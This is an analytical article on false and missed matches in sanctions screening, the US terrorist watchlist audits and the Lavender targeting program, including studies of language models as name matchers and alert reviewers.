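The FCA has also tested the software directly. According to UK Finance, a trade association, firms run an artificial data set supplied for the test through their own screening systems. The FCA reports that 90% of the alerts raised correctly identified the sanctioned party when names matched exactly, and 75% did when the spelling varied slightly. These figures may be detection rates, because the FCA presents them as evidence of how well firms identify sanctioned people, although its wording literally describes precision, the share of alerts that were correct. If so, the systems missed a quarter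 of the sanctioned names when the spelling varied slightly. Performance improved as the tests went on. Some firms could not explain why their systems had missed a category of names and had to ask the vendor.

### A terrorist alert on a credit report

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealership ordered a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit-reporting companies, and its first page carried an alert that his name matched the OFAC database. A salesman told him that he was on "a terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car. The report gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976 and listed the two sanctioned men he supposedly matched, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s, but nobody at the dealership treated the difference as a reason to doubt the match. His wife bought the car in her own name,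 and Ramirez cancelled a family holiday abroad.

*Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion in the lawsuit that followed, explains how the alert got there. TransUnion had begun selling the alerts in 2002 to lenders who feared fines for dealing with sanctioned people. A vendor's software compared only first and last names, although TransUnion required at least one further identifier for other damaging information, such as tax liens. TransUnion had convinced itself that its legal duty to ensure accuracy didn't cover the sanctions data because the vendor held the data.

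TransUnion had several warnings. Sandra Cortez, another car buyer with a false alert, sued in 2005 and won. In August 2010, a different appeals court observed that the company could have checked birth dates. That October, OFAC complained that a product without "rudimentary checks" could harm innocent consumers. TransUnion changed the wording from "match" to "potential match" and began to require exact agreement on both names, which cut its false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. The opinion does not define this rate, but if it means the share of all consumers searched, the improved version still produced 5,000 false alerts per million people. TransUnion presented no data showing that any of its alerts had ever been correct.

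When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent a credit report with the alert removed. The next day it sent a separate letter calling him a potential match, with no instructions for disputing the match. Another 8,184 people who requested their reports between January and July 2011 received the same kind of letter, and Ramirez sued on behalf of all 8,185. During those seven months, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential lenders, but not on the other 6,332. A jury awarded the group about $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit cut to about $40 million.

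In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that most of the people with inaccurate alerts in TransUnion's files had no right to sue. Howe (2021), in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*, explains that federal courts can hear a claim only from someone who has suffered a concrete harm, and that a breach of the law is not enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, accepted that the 1,853 people whose reports were sent to businesses had suffered such a harm, because falsely telling a business that someone may be a terrorist closely resembles defamation. An inaccurate alert that stayed in TransUnion's files did not count as a concrete harm. The claims about the confusing letters failed for everyone except Ramirez, because nobody else had shown that they had opened the letters.

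Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that Congress had given each consumer a right to accurate records, and that courts had long treated the violation of such a right as enough to sue. Justice Elena Kagan, who also dissented, called the decision a "tool of judicial aggrandizement". The parties settled for $9 million, and a court approved the settlement in December 2022. The consumers' lawyers estimated payments of more than $2,000 each, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ramirez case reaches final approval of class settlement* (2023). The settlement also let any of the 6,332 claim a share by proving that TransUnion had sent their report to someone.

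Under the majority's rule, people can recover damages only if the error about them has spread. TransUnion used the same defective method for all 8,185 people, but which of them could sue depended on who had applied for credit in a particular seven months. The rule fits the ordinary idea that a lie nobody hears does no damage. But it also removes a reason to fix a bad match while it is still harmless in a file, when it is cheapest to fix.

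### Why banks tolerate false alerts

US sanctions law imposes **strict liability** in civil cases, so OFAC can fine a firm for dealing with a listed person even if the firm did not know who it was dealing with. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a study of sanctions matching, puts fines for compliance failures in the hundreds of millions of dollars. TransUnion's $9 million for thousands of false matches is small by comparison. In its action against the payments company Payoneer, OFAC counted "weak algorithms" as an aggravating factor, according to the commentary *OFAC Lists FAQ 892*.

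If reviewing an alert costs a bank *c* and missing a listed person costs it *L*, a review is worth its cost whenever the probability of a true match exceeds *c*/*L*. With invented but reasonable values of $20 and $10 million, the bank should review any alert with more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of being a true match. This calculation leaves out the customer's lost time. Adding $200 for it raises the threshold only to about 1 in 45,000.

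A low threshold is therefore easy to defend as long as an alert only prompts someone to check the match. Regulators have good reasons to want it low. The FCA reports that some customers move their money out soon after a government lists them or a company they control, and the money may be impossible to recover. An innocent customer, by contrast, can usually prove who they are with a passport. Firms reported £37 billion frozen in the UK in 2024–25, so the sums at risk are large.

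The defence fails once somebody acts on the alert without checking it. The Nissan salesman faced a possible fine if he sold the car to a terrorist but would lose only a commission if he turned away an innocent man, and he refused even to check. A bank can reason the same way about a customer whose name raises an alert with every transfer. If an account earns $50 a year and requires four $20 reviews, closing it saves the bank money and is legal in many circumstances. Bankers call dropping customers to avoid such costs **de-risking**. The FCA's findings don't include a count of innocent customers who lost accounts this way, so the scale of the practice is unclear.

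Too many alerts can also cause missed matches. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the FCA found in 2023 that some screening tools were so sensitive that they produced an unmanageable number of false alerts, while others were not sensitive enough. One bank in the FCA's 2026 findings processed salary payments linked to ships associated with sanctioned people because analysts, under pressure to meet internal targets, had skipped mandatory checks. A bank that lowers its match threshold without hiring more reviewers may catch fewer listed people.

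### Whether language models can help

A program that interpreted names better could reduce both kinds of error. Allen and Hatfield tested this on 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. For each one they made an identical copy, an obvious non-match, a variant that a reader should accept (such as "Ltd" for "Limited") and a near miss that a reader should reject (such as "Haven Banking Co." for "Havin Bank Limited"). That gave 2,756 pairs. They used GPT-4o to help write the variants and near misses, and reviewed the results. They then compared four large language models with several fuzzy-matching methods at thresholds from 80 to 95.

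On average, the language models made 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true ones. These results don't show how well the models would screen people for a bank. Allen and Hatfield left out individuals' names because many of those on OFAC's lists are transliterations, and half of their pairs were true matches. If the 92% reduction did carry over to the imaginary bank above, its 500 false alerts would fall to 40, but four in five of its alerts would still be false.

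The language models were also slow, taking about 0.45 seconds per pair. Comparing a million customers with 7,000 list entries one pair at a time would take them a century, compared with about a day and a half for the fuzzy methods. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose using fuzzy matching for the clear cases and a language model only for the uncertain ones, which nearly halved the running time without losing accuracy. Verifex advertises a perfect score on what it calls the Federal Reserve's benchmark and attributes the Fed's best result to GPT-4o, but Allen and Hatfield excluded GPT-4o from their main comparison because it had been used to help write the test.

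Huyut tested three language models as first reviewers, all of which a bank could run on its own computers. For each alert, the models received the full list entry and a written policy that let them dismiss the alert only on clear evidence. He compared them with a simple rule that dismissed an alert only when the birth dates conflicted. Of 1,653 innocent customers with alerts, the rule sent 298 on to the second reviewer, while the models sent 206, 86 and 7. The models did better mainly because they could distinguish between similar surnames, which the rule could not.

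The models also wrongly cleared between 17 and 25 of the 1,117 listed people who had alerts. The rule appeared to miss 20, but only because of a mistake that Huyut later found in his own test data. His program for making small changes to birth dates had sometimes made large ones, giving 21 listed people dates that conflicted with the list. The rule's 20 apparent misses were therefore correct under the policy. Without those 21 people, the rule missed nobody and the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%, too many to pass the safety test that Huyut had set in advance. One model treated small discrepancies in dates as conflicts, another treated reordered or mistyped names as different names, and the third sometimes cleared people even when its own reasoning supported escalating them. Huyut recommends using such models only after a fixed date check and sending every doubt about a name to a person.

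Fuzzy matching raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed customers, about four times as many as a typical model later cleared by mistake when reviewing alerts. A better reviewer would not catch these 83, because it sees only the customers who trigger an alert.

From July 2027, EU law will require meaningful human involvement when a bank relies on an automated system to refuse or end a customer relationship, and the customer will be able to demand an explanation and challenge the decision. OpenSanctions, which publishes sanctions data and matching software, recommends in *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) building on traditional methods first, partly because every action needs to be explained and audited.

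Whether a 2% miss rate is acceptable depends on how many of a bank's customers are on the list. A bank with ten has about a one in five chance of clearing at least one by mistake. At the invented $10 million per miss, the expected cost is about $2 million, enough to pay for 100,000 reviews at $20 each. A bank with no listed customers loses nothing and saves the reviewers' time. In the FCA's returns, 95% of the firms that screened customers had found no true customer match in years, so most banks could run such a model for a long time without finding out whether it would catch one.

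## What audits of terrorist watchlists found

The US terrorist watchlist is not public, unlike sanctions lists, where a bank customer whose name raises an alert can read the entry and point out the differences. Much of what is known about the watchlist's accuracy therefore comes from official auditors with access to the records. Justice Department auditors examined it in 2005, 2007 and 2009. Neither of two percentages from their reports, 38% and 35%, is the share of listed people who are innocent, though both are easy to mistake for it.

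### Records and people

The FBI's new Terrorist Screening Center created the list in March 2004 by merging watchlists from different agencies. The centre makes a separate record for each combination of a person's identifying details, so a suspect with two possible birth dates has two records. In 2007, Glenn Fine, then the Justice Department's inspector general, told a Senate committee that the list had 724,442 records for about 300,000 people (*Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*).

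The watchlist has grown a great deal since. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* reports that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, counted more than one million people on it, about 6,000 of them Americans. The centre does not publish the number. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of about two million at the end of 2023, but it is unclear whether the two figures measure the same thing.

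### Copies that disagreed

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2005) found that the centre was running two versions of the watchlist that should have been identical. In January 2005 one had 455,002 active records and the other 237,615. The centre had narrowed the gap to about 40,200 by March.

The auditors then traced records from the supplying agencies to the smaller version of the watchlist. Of 59 FBI records, eight were missing and five contained inaccuracies. Of 51 records from the main intelligence database, three were missing and 12 conflicted with one or both versions. One source record described a man in connection with lost or stolen passports and listed no birth date. On the watchlist, the same record described a woman who belonged to a terrorist group and listed a birth date.

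Two FBI records were missing because the person who normally sent the daily update was out of the office and nobody else sent it. Other errors came from the program the FBI used to convert its records. Each record had a handling code, which tells police how to treat the person, and a category describing the threat. The centre's rule paired the lowest handling code with people not considered dangerous. FBI staff said they had been told the opposite, so their program labelled people with that code armed and dangerous. The program repeated the mistake every time it ran, whereas a colleague might have noticed a clerk making it after a few records.

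Across the whole database, at least 31,954 records had an "armed and dangerous" category, in some cases hijacker or hostage taker, but carried the lowest handling code, which did not require an officer to phone the centre. Officials could not explain the mismatch at the time. Depending on which was wrong, the category or the code, the mismatch could put police in danger or lead them to treat a harmless person as violent.

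### What the 38 percent measured

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General audited the watchlist again in 2007, when the centre had 34 people working on data quality. Auditors examined 105 records that had already passed the centre's routine checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them, about 40 records. In 35 records, identifying details differed between the watchlist and the databases that supplied it or received copies. Seven records were not reaching every screening system that should have had them, and five had the wrong handling instructions. Some records had more than one fault.

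None of these tests checked whether the person deserved to be on the list. The 38% would include a real terrorist's record with two conflicting birth dates, but not an innocent person's record with consistent details. The figure concerns the data that screeners use to match people. If an analyst enters the wrong birth date for a listed man, screeners are less likely to recognise him and more likely to mistake a stranger with the same name and that birth date for him.

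The auditors also checked 15 records that had been through a special review of the No Fly List and found no data errors. The sample is small, but chance probably doesn't explain the difference. If 38% of such records had been faulty, a random sample of 15 would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing no faulty records. The special review examined all the information about each person. In the routine checks, some analysts read every document behind a record and others relied on a summary. They had a few days' training, and nobody regularly spot-checked their work.

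Auditors picked the records in both samples by judgment instead of at random, so the 38% can't be projected to the whole list, where the figure could be higher or lower.

A smaller test suggests that many of the inconsistencies came from the way the FBI submitted records of international suspects. The auditors looked at 50 FBI additions and changes to the list, half for domestic suspects and half for international ones. The domestic records were generally accurate, but 16 of the international records had inconsistent details. The same FBI unit handled both kinds. It sent domestic nominations to the centre, which distributed them. For international suspects, it typed the details straight into a police database, often adding information from case files, and sent only the original form to the National Counterterrorism Center. Analysts there might add details of their own, which often did not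 reach the police database, so each copy lacked details that the other had.

### Duplicates and records that did not belong

The auditors searched the whole watchlist for records with the same five core identifying details, and found 2,533 repeated combinations covering more than 6,262 records. The same kind of search of the smaller database in 2005 had found 31 duplicate records. The centre could not say how many of the newly found records were true duplicates, since most had different identity numbers in the intelligence database that supplied them. In at least 20% of the cases, the records differed on the person's details, how to handle the person or which screening systems should receive the records. Two agencies had nominated one man separately, and only one of his records included a warning that he was armed and dangerous and had a federal warrant against him.

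Here the files may have listed one person as two, the opposite of merging the records of two men named Tomas Varga. Such an error can also hurt an innocent person, because an official who corrects one record may leave the other unchanged.

The centre itself had found another group of 2,682 records in September 2006 that were not going to any screening system. Working with the National Counterterrorism Center, it determined that 2,118 did not belong on the watchlist. Eight of the remaining 564 should have been reaching screeners. The 2,118 records are the clearest evidence in the 2007 audit of entries that should not have existed, but they are weak evidence of harm, because airport and border systems weren't receiving them. They are also weak evidence about the other records, since the centre found this group by looking for records that no screening system was receiving.

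One deletion request, carried out late, caused two errors in the same person's listing. In December 2006 the centre processed the request, but the older version of its database did not carry it out and kept sending the name to screeners for nearly two months. In February 2007 the National Counterterrorism Center nominated the person again. Two weeks later the old database carried out the December deletion, which removed the newly valid entry for about a month.

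### The No Fly review

The special review began in July 2006, when the No Fly List had 71,872 records. The centre borrowed ten air marshals and reviewed every record. It decided that 22,412 records should move to the less severe Selectee List and that 5,086 should be on neither list. By the end of January 2007, it concluded that the No Fly List should have 34,230 records, less than half the original number.

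The review accounts for 27,498 of those changes, or about 38% of the starting number. The match with the other 38% is a coincidence. Ordinary additions and deletions made in the meantime account for the rest of the fall, so the figures do not subtract neatly. Most of the affected people remained under suspicion, but the centre had decided that the government was treating them too severely. Only the 5,086 records came off both aviation lists, and even those people may have stayed on the wider watchlist.

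The centre held back its corrections until the review was nearly complete, and sent the first on 19 January 2007. The National Counterterrorism Center and the airlines could process only 500 to 1,000 corrections a day, so a person might have stayed on the No Fly List for as long as nine months after the centre decided they shouldn't be there. Reviewing every record carefully worked, but it was slow, and the whole watchlist was about ten times as long as the No Fly List and growing by more than 20,000 records a month.

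### What the 35 percent measured

For *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General obtained a file of 68,669 identities (records, not people) attributed to the FBI in the watchlist. The office found that 23,911 of them (35%) came from FBI cases without a current classification as international terrorism, domestic terrorism or bombing.

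A case classification is a filing label. It may be out of date because the FBI closed the investigation years ago, in which case the person should usually have come off the list. But it may also be out of date because the FBI replaced that label with a new one while the investigation continued. To find out which, the auditors opened the files of every such person at three field offices, in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis. There were 101 people with 261 identities:

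- For 39, the FBI was still investigating or could justify the listing, and only the label needed fixing.
- For 59, it had closed the case or could not justify keeping the person on the list, and it removed them.
- The other three were a person whom the National Counterterrorism Center wanted to keep, a transferred case that the FBI had handled correctly, and a bad data import.

A further sample of 39 records from FBI headquarters was worse. For 31 of them, the FBI had closed the case or could not say why the person was listed.

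The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, titled its press release *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist*. Its Washington director said the audit "strongly suggests that hundreds of thousands of people are being wrongly identified as terrorists". The release includes no calculation, but 35% of the 1.1 million identities then on the watchlist would be 385,000. That calculation would treat every outdated label as a mistaken listing, although more than a third of the people whose files the auditors opened at the field offices still belonged on the list. It would also apply a figure for the FBI's records to a list about 16 times as long, most of which came from outside the FBI. Finally, it would count identities as people. The 1.1 million identities belonged to an estimated 400,000 people, and 35% of 400,000 is 140,000.

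Some newspapers misreported the figure too. Courthouse News (2009) wrote that 35% of 68,669 "suspected terrorists" were on the list because of outdated information, which also mistakes records for people. Newsday was more accurate, describing entries from cases that the FBI hadn't classified as terrorism.

If the three field offices had been typical, the 23,911 identities would have belonged to about 9,300 people, and about 5,400 of them should have come off the list. This is only a rough illustration, because the auditors warned against projecting from their samples and the 101 people came from only 29 investigations. But the FBI's reply to the audit suggests a similar order of magnitude, since it said the FBI had reviewed about 12,000 people and removed several thousand. The audit thus supports a claim that thousands of people, but not "hundreds of thousands", stayed on the list too long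 because of the FBI's poor record-keeping.

Most of the entries that the auditors wanted removed seem to have been outdated rather than wrong from the start. The FBI had opened a case on the person, then closed it and left the entry in place. The 59 people stayed on the list an average of 1,112 days, just over three years, longer than they should have. Two of them had died. Officials, mostly local police and Homeland Security staff, encountered ten of them a total of 49 times. The Secret Service encountered one at the White House, shortly before a scheduled meeting with the president.

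The auditors separately tested how the FBI handled 85 recently closed cases. It had removed 61 people (72%) late, after 60 days on average, and had wrongly kept seven. The median for the late removals was 26 days, so a few very long delays raised the average. The FBI had no deadline for removals at the time, so the auditors applied its ten-working-day limit for nominations, which it later adopted for removals too. The late rate is therefore less alarming than the three-year delays. Still, officials had 13 encounters with nine of these people before the FBI removed them, and at least once a stale record led officials to mistake somebody else for a former suspect.

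### Entries that nobody had examined

The same audit contained stronger evidence for the ACLU's view that the system was broken. The 35% did not include most of the people the FBI had nominated without investigating. An official in the FBI's fingerprint division estimated that it had nominated about 50,000 military detainees since 2002, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq. The division did not review the cases. Its staff saw their job as passing on names from the Defense Department, which had used its own criteria to decide who counted as a terrorist. Officials at the National Counterterrorism Center worried about how little information came with these names. Nobody had a formal process for updating or removing them.

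The FBI's hostage rescue team also took fingerprints abroad. Its work and that of another FBI team led to more than 2,800 nominations. Members of the rescue team told the auditors that they had not known their work put anyone on a watchlist. FBI attachés in embassies abroad also sent in names, sometimes from host governments, with little or no independent analysis. When the auditors asked about 11 such entries, the current attaché did not know why a predecessor had nominated the people. For a time, the National Counterterrorism Center had treated the FBI's ordinary intelligence reports as nominations, although the FBI had not intended most of them as nominations.

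It is unknown how many of these people had no connection to terrorism. The auditors did not test the evidence against the detainees, and an entry with little supporting information may still be correct. But if a file gives no reason for a listing, a reviewer can't tell whether the reason was bad or no longer applies. The fingerprint division stopped sending nominations directly in late 2008, and agreed with the Defense Department that the military would submit its own.

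### The case for the list

Congress and the intelligence agencies credit the watchlist with helping officials find and arrest known or suspected terrorists, according to a press release from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2025) about its January 2025 report. When screeners cannot rule out a match, they phone the Terrorist Screening Center. According to a summary of the 2007 audit by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, there were more than 99,000 such encounters between December 2003 and May 2007. The person matched the entry in 53% of them and was somebody else in 43%, while 3% were inconclusive.

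The 43% is not the watchlist's false-match rate, because screeners resolve many false matches without calling and were checking about 270 million people a month. The 53% also doesn't show that the list was right about some 53,000 encounters, because a match establishes only that the officer had found the person named in the entry. A former suspect whose case the FBI had closed three years earlier would still count as a match.

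The agencies' better argument is that leaving a name off the list can lead to deaths. The CIA knew about two of the future September 11 hijackers in early 2000 but did not put them on a watchlist until August 2001, when both were already in the United States. The 2009 audit found that the FBI had still failed to nominate at least one suspect in 32 of 216 terrorism investigations. One agent said he had forgotten the paperwork. Agents had found new passport numbers or other official identifiers in 12 of 56 open cases, and in eight of those 12 they failed to add at least one to the watchlist. Many agents did not realise that border officers and police relied on copies of the record.

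Auditors found at least 13 occasions when someone whose name matched that of a suspect missing from the watchlist, or added to it late, crossed the border or tried to. Some of these travelers may have been other people with the same names, and the auditors did not report that any of them harmed anyone.

The danger of missing a terrorist is a good reason to list people on modest evidence, but not to keep them listed after the FBI has investigated them and closed the case, unless somebody can explain why they are still a threat. The FBI agreed and removed the 59. Outdated records may also make real suspects harder to find, since each one can produce matches that a screener has to rule out. Most of the failures these audits found involved no trade-off between security and fairness, because the same neglected paperwork left suspects off the list and former suspects on it.

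### Since 2009

The FBI objected that the 2009 figures predated its reforms, which included training more than 10,000 staff, appointing watchlist coordinators in its field offices and checking weekly for newly closed cases. The auditors replied that much of this had resulted from their own findings, and that in the FBI's latest internal test, field offices still met their deadline only a little over 60% of the time. A later audit found progress. According to Courthouse News, it identified no terrorism suspects whom the FBI had failed to nominate. Removals were still slow for people not under investigation, taking about 78 days after the FBI decided that they no longer posed a threat.

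The privacy board's 2025 report recommended further improvements, but the board has since lost most of its capacity to push for them. All but one of its members left in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The homeland-security news site HSToday reports that GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies in March 2025 to help prevent and correct watchlist problems such as misidentification.

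The table gives the numerator and denominator of each main figure. The auditors chose their samples and field offices by judgement, so the sampled figures apply only to the records or cases they examined.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% (2007) | About 40 records with errors or inconsistencies | 105 records that had passed routine checks | Conflicting details, wrong handling instructions or missing copies, which can cause false and missed matches |
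| 0% (2007) | 0 records with data errors | 15 records from the No Fly review | The same |
| 79% (2007) | 2,118 records that did not belong | 2,682 records that reached no screening system | Wrong listings or stale records, inactive in screening |
| 2,533 (2007) | Repeated combinations of five details, covering more than 6,262 records | Roughly 700,000 records on the watchlist | Possible duplicates, some with conflicting instructions |
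| 38% (No Fly review) | 27,498 records moved to the Selectee List or taken off both lists | 71,872 records at the start | Treatment more severe than the centre thought justified |
| 43% (2003–2007) | About 43,000 encounters with somebody not on the list | More than 99,000 encounters that screeners referred to the centre | False matches that the centre resolved |
| 35% (2009) | 23,911 identities without a current terrorism classification | 68,669 identities attributed to the FBI | Outdated or non-terrorism labels, only some of them on stale records |
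| 58% (2009) | 59 people whom the FBI removed | 101 people with such labels at three field offices | Mostly stale records |
| 79% (2009) | 31 records with a closed case or no known reason | 39 records with such labels from FBI headquarters | Stale records or unexplained listings |
| 72% (2009) | 61 late removals | 85 closed cases | Temporarily stale records |
| 8% (2009) | 7 people wrongly kept on the list | 85 closed cases | Stale records |
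| 15% (2009) | 32 investigations with a suspect whom the FBI had not nominated | 216 investigations | Missing entries |
| 67% (2009) | 8 cases in which agents failed to add a new identifier | 12 cases in which they had found one | Incomplete records, which can cause false and missed matches |

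## Scoring people for inclusion on a list

Many of the US watchlist's problems began before any screener looked for a match, when agencies nominated people whose cases nobody had examined. Some governments now use software to choose people for a list. A program rates a whole population, or compares it with another database, and officials treat the people it picks out as suspected militants, extremists or candidates for deportation.

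Deciding whether someone fits a category, such as arms trafficker, can be much harder than deciding whether two records describe the same person. A freight broker named Tomas Varga and an arms dealer named Tomas Varga either are or aren't the same man, and a fingerprint would settle it. But whether the broker is an arms trafficker depends on what officials count as trafficking, and the evidence may not be in any file. If a program wrongly lists him as a trafficker, no identity check will catch the error.

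### How a program scores people

The best-known example is Lavender, a program that Israel's signals-intelligence unit developed and the army reportedly used to find targets in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The Israeli military disputes this, but two of its senior officers had described a very similar tool before the war, one in a 2021 book and the other in a 2023 lecture.

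Such a tool needs labelled examples, in this case people whom analysts already believe to be militants. Analysts describe everyone in the population by features, such as phone contacts or changes of address. The program finds which combinations of features are more common among the labelled people than among everyone else, and scores each person by how closely they resemble the labelled group. An officer chooses a cut-off, and everyone who scores above it becomes a candidate for the list.

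Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that the tool in the lecture was either Lavender or another program built on the same technology. It identifies the method as **positive-unlabeled learning**. The training data includes some confirmed members of the group but no confirmed non-members, because nobody has established that the rest of the population are civilians. The program can therefore learn only how labelled people differ from unlabelled people, some of whom are also militants.

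Elkan and Noto, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008), showed how to get from there to the probability that matters. Let *c* be the share of all militants whom analysts have already labelled. If those are a random selection of militants, then for a person with given features:

probability of being a militant = probability of being labelled / *c*

Suppose that 8% of the people with a certain pattern of calls have been labelled as militants. If analysts have labelled a tenth of all militants, the probability that a person with this pattern is a militant is 80%. If they have labelled a fifth, it is 40%. People are ranked the same way in both cases, but the number of innocent people above the cut-off is very different. To know *c*, the fraction of militants who have been labelled, the agency must know how many militants there are, but it is using the program partly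 because it doesn't know who they are.

### Where the errors enter

The labelled militants were probably not a random selection either. An officer +972 Magazine calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and so didn't know who they were. Yet most of the people the program marked were supposedly junior. If the labelled examples were mainly better-known operatives, the program was identifying junior operatives by their resemblance to a different group.

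Some of the labels may also have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, who do rescue work, in the training data. A program that learned to treat those workers' calling patterns as signs of militancy would also give high ratings to other people who make similar calls. The mislabelling could also make the program look more accurate in tests than it is, because testers who count rescue workers as operatives would mark high ratings for them as correct.

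The category was not clearly defined. One source asked whether it included a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who left years ago. On a watchlist, the second man's entry would be called a stale record, but a program may have no feature that shows he left. Human Rights Watch adds that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups, and worries that similarly broad definitions could be used to train tools like Lavender.

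Features cause a different problem, because each stands in for something the agency can't observe. The 2021 book suggests that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often could raise a person's rating. A militant avoiding surveillance may well do all three, but so may one of his relatives, and in a war many civilians lose their phones and flee their homes. A feature that was informative in peacetime can therefore become nearly useless when the army most wants to rely on it. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the people Lavender marked by mistake included police, relatives of militants, men with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned.

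Officers can also change the cut-off at any time without new evidence about anyone. B. described constant pressure to produce targets, and said that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said that when officers defined an operative more broadly, the program began to bring up civil defence staff and police officers. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinion article, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of similar pressure from senior leaders. Two days into the war, the chief of staff reportedly told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000.

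Lowering a cut-off adds people about whom the program is less confident than those already on the list, so the error rate among them is higher than the average for the longer list. Suppose that 95% of the 20,000 highest-rated people are militants, but only 60% of the next 17,000. The precision of the longer list is 79%, and 6,800 of its 7,800 wrong names come from the extension. An officer who had checked only the first 20,000 names would have no reason to expect so many errors among the rest.

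### What the sources and the military say about Lavender

Four of the six officers said Lavender had at one point marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. B. described this as the peak and said the number changed all the time, "because it depends on where you set the bar". No public source shows how many of the people on the list the army attacked.

The officers said the army first used Lavender as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking mainly that the target was a man.

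The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. Under its directives, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions in the directives.

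The military repeated its main points in December 2026, after the Guardian released an online documentary co-directed by Abraham. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026), the military said that AI tools had never selected targets autonomously and that the people interviewed had worked mainly on early intelligence gathering. The Guardian replied that some of them had taken part in the final approval of strikes. Figures on how often officers overrode the tools' recommendations would be the most useful evidence on this point, but the military has not published them.

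Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the two accounts are compatible because the military describes what the tools were designed to do and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure in the first weeks. A former military lawyer replied that Elliott had relied uncritically on unnamed sources and that the army may have used the technology to reduce harm to civilians. Elliott's explanation is plausible for the claim about verification, since a directive can require an independent examination that analysts then don't carry out. The other part of the denial is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture in which the head of the intelligence unit's AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said "we rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people made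 the final decisions.

The testimony has weaknesses too. All six officers are anonymous, and Meyer (2024) wrote in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that Fortune could not verify their accounts. The officers also disagree about dates. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the tracking systems came to include everyone Lavender had marked. If the first officer is right, most of the strikes on junior militants may have come before the accuracy check that supposedly justified them.

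### What "90% accurate" could mean

Most discussions of Lavender repeat the 90% accuracy figure, or the corresponding 10% error rate, without specifying what it is a percentage of. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), for example, refers to a "10% identification error margin". The number of civilians implied by that error rate depends on which people the checkers sampled.

If they sampled people whom the program had marked, the 90% is precision. On a list of 37,000, about 3,700 names would be wrong.

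If the 90% instead describes how well the program sorts the whole population, the result is far worse. Suppose that an illustrative population of 550,000 adult men includes 37,000 militants. The program flags 90% of the militants (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 90% of the other men (its **specificity**, which is one minus the false positive rate).

| | Militants | Other men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
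| Flagged | 33,300 | 51,300 | 84,600 |
| Not flagged | 3,700 | 461,700 | 465,400 |
| Total | 37,000 | 513,000 | 550,000 |

Only about 39% of the men flagged would be militants. The list would include 51,300 civilians, almost 14 times as many as under the first reading.

The reporting suggests that the figure is the program's precision. +972 Magazine wrote that the staff had checked a sample of "targets selected by the AI system", and B. understood the figure to mean that a tenth of the people on the list were not in Hamas's military wing. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) is less specific. It refers to a random sample of the program's "predictions", which could include people it had rated as civilians. The size of the list also supports precision. In the table the program flags 84,600 men, more than twice the reported peak, so the second reading doesn't fit unless the army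 had also raised the cut-off.

Even so, 3,700 is an uncertain estimate. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names on a list of 37,000. Staff also drew the sample before officers lowered the cut-off, so it is weak evidence about the people added as a result.

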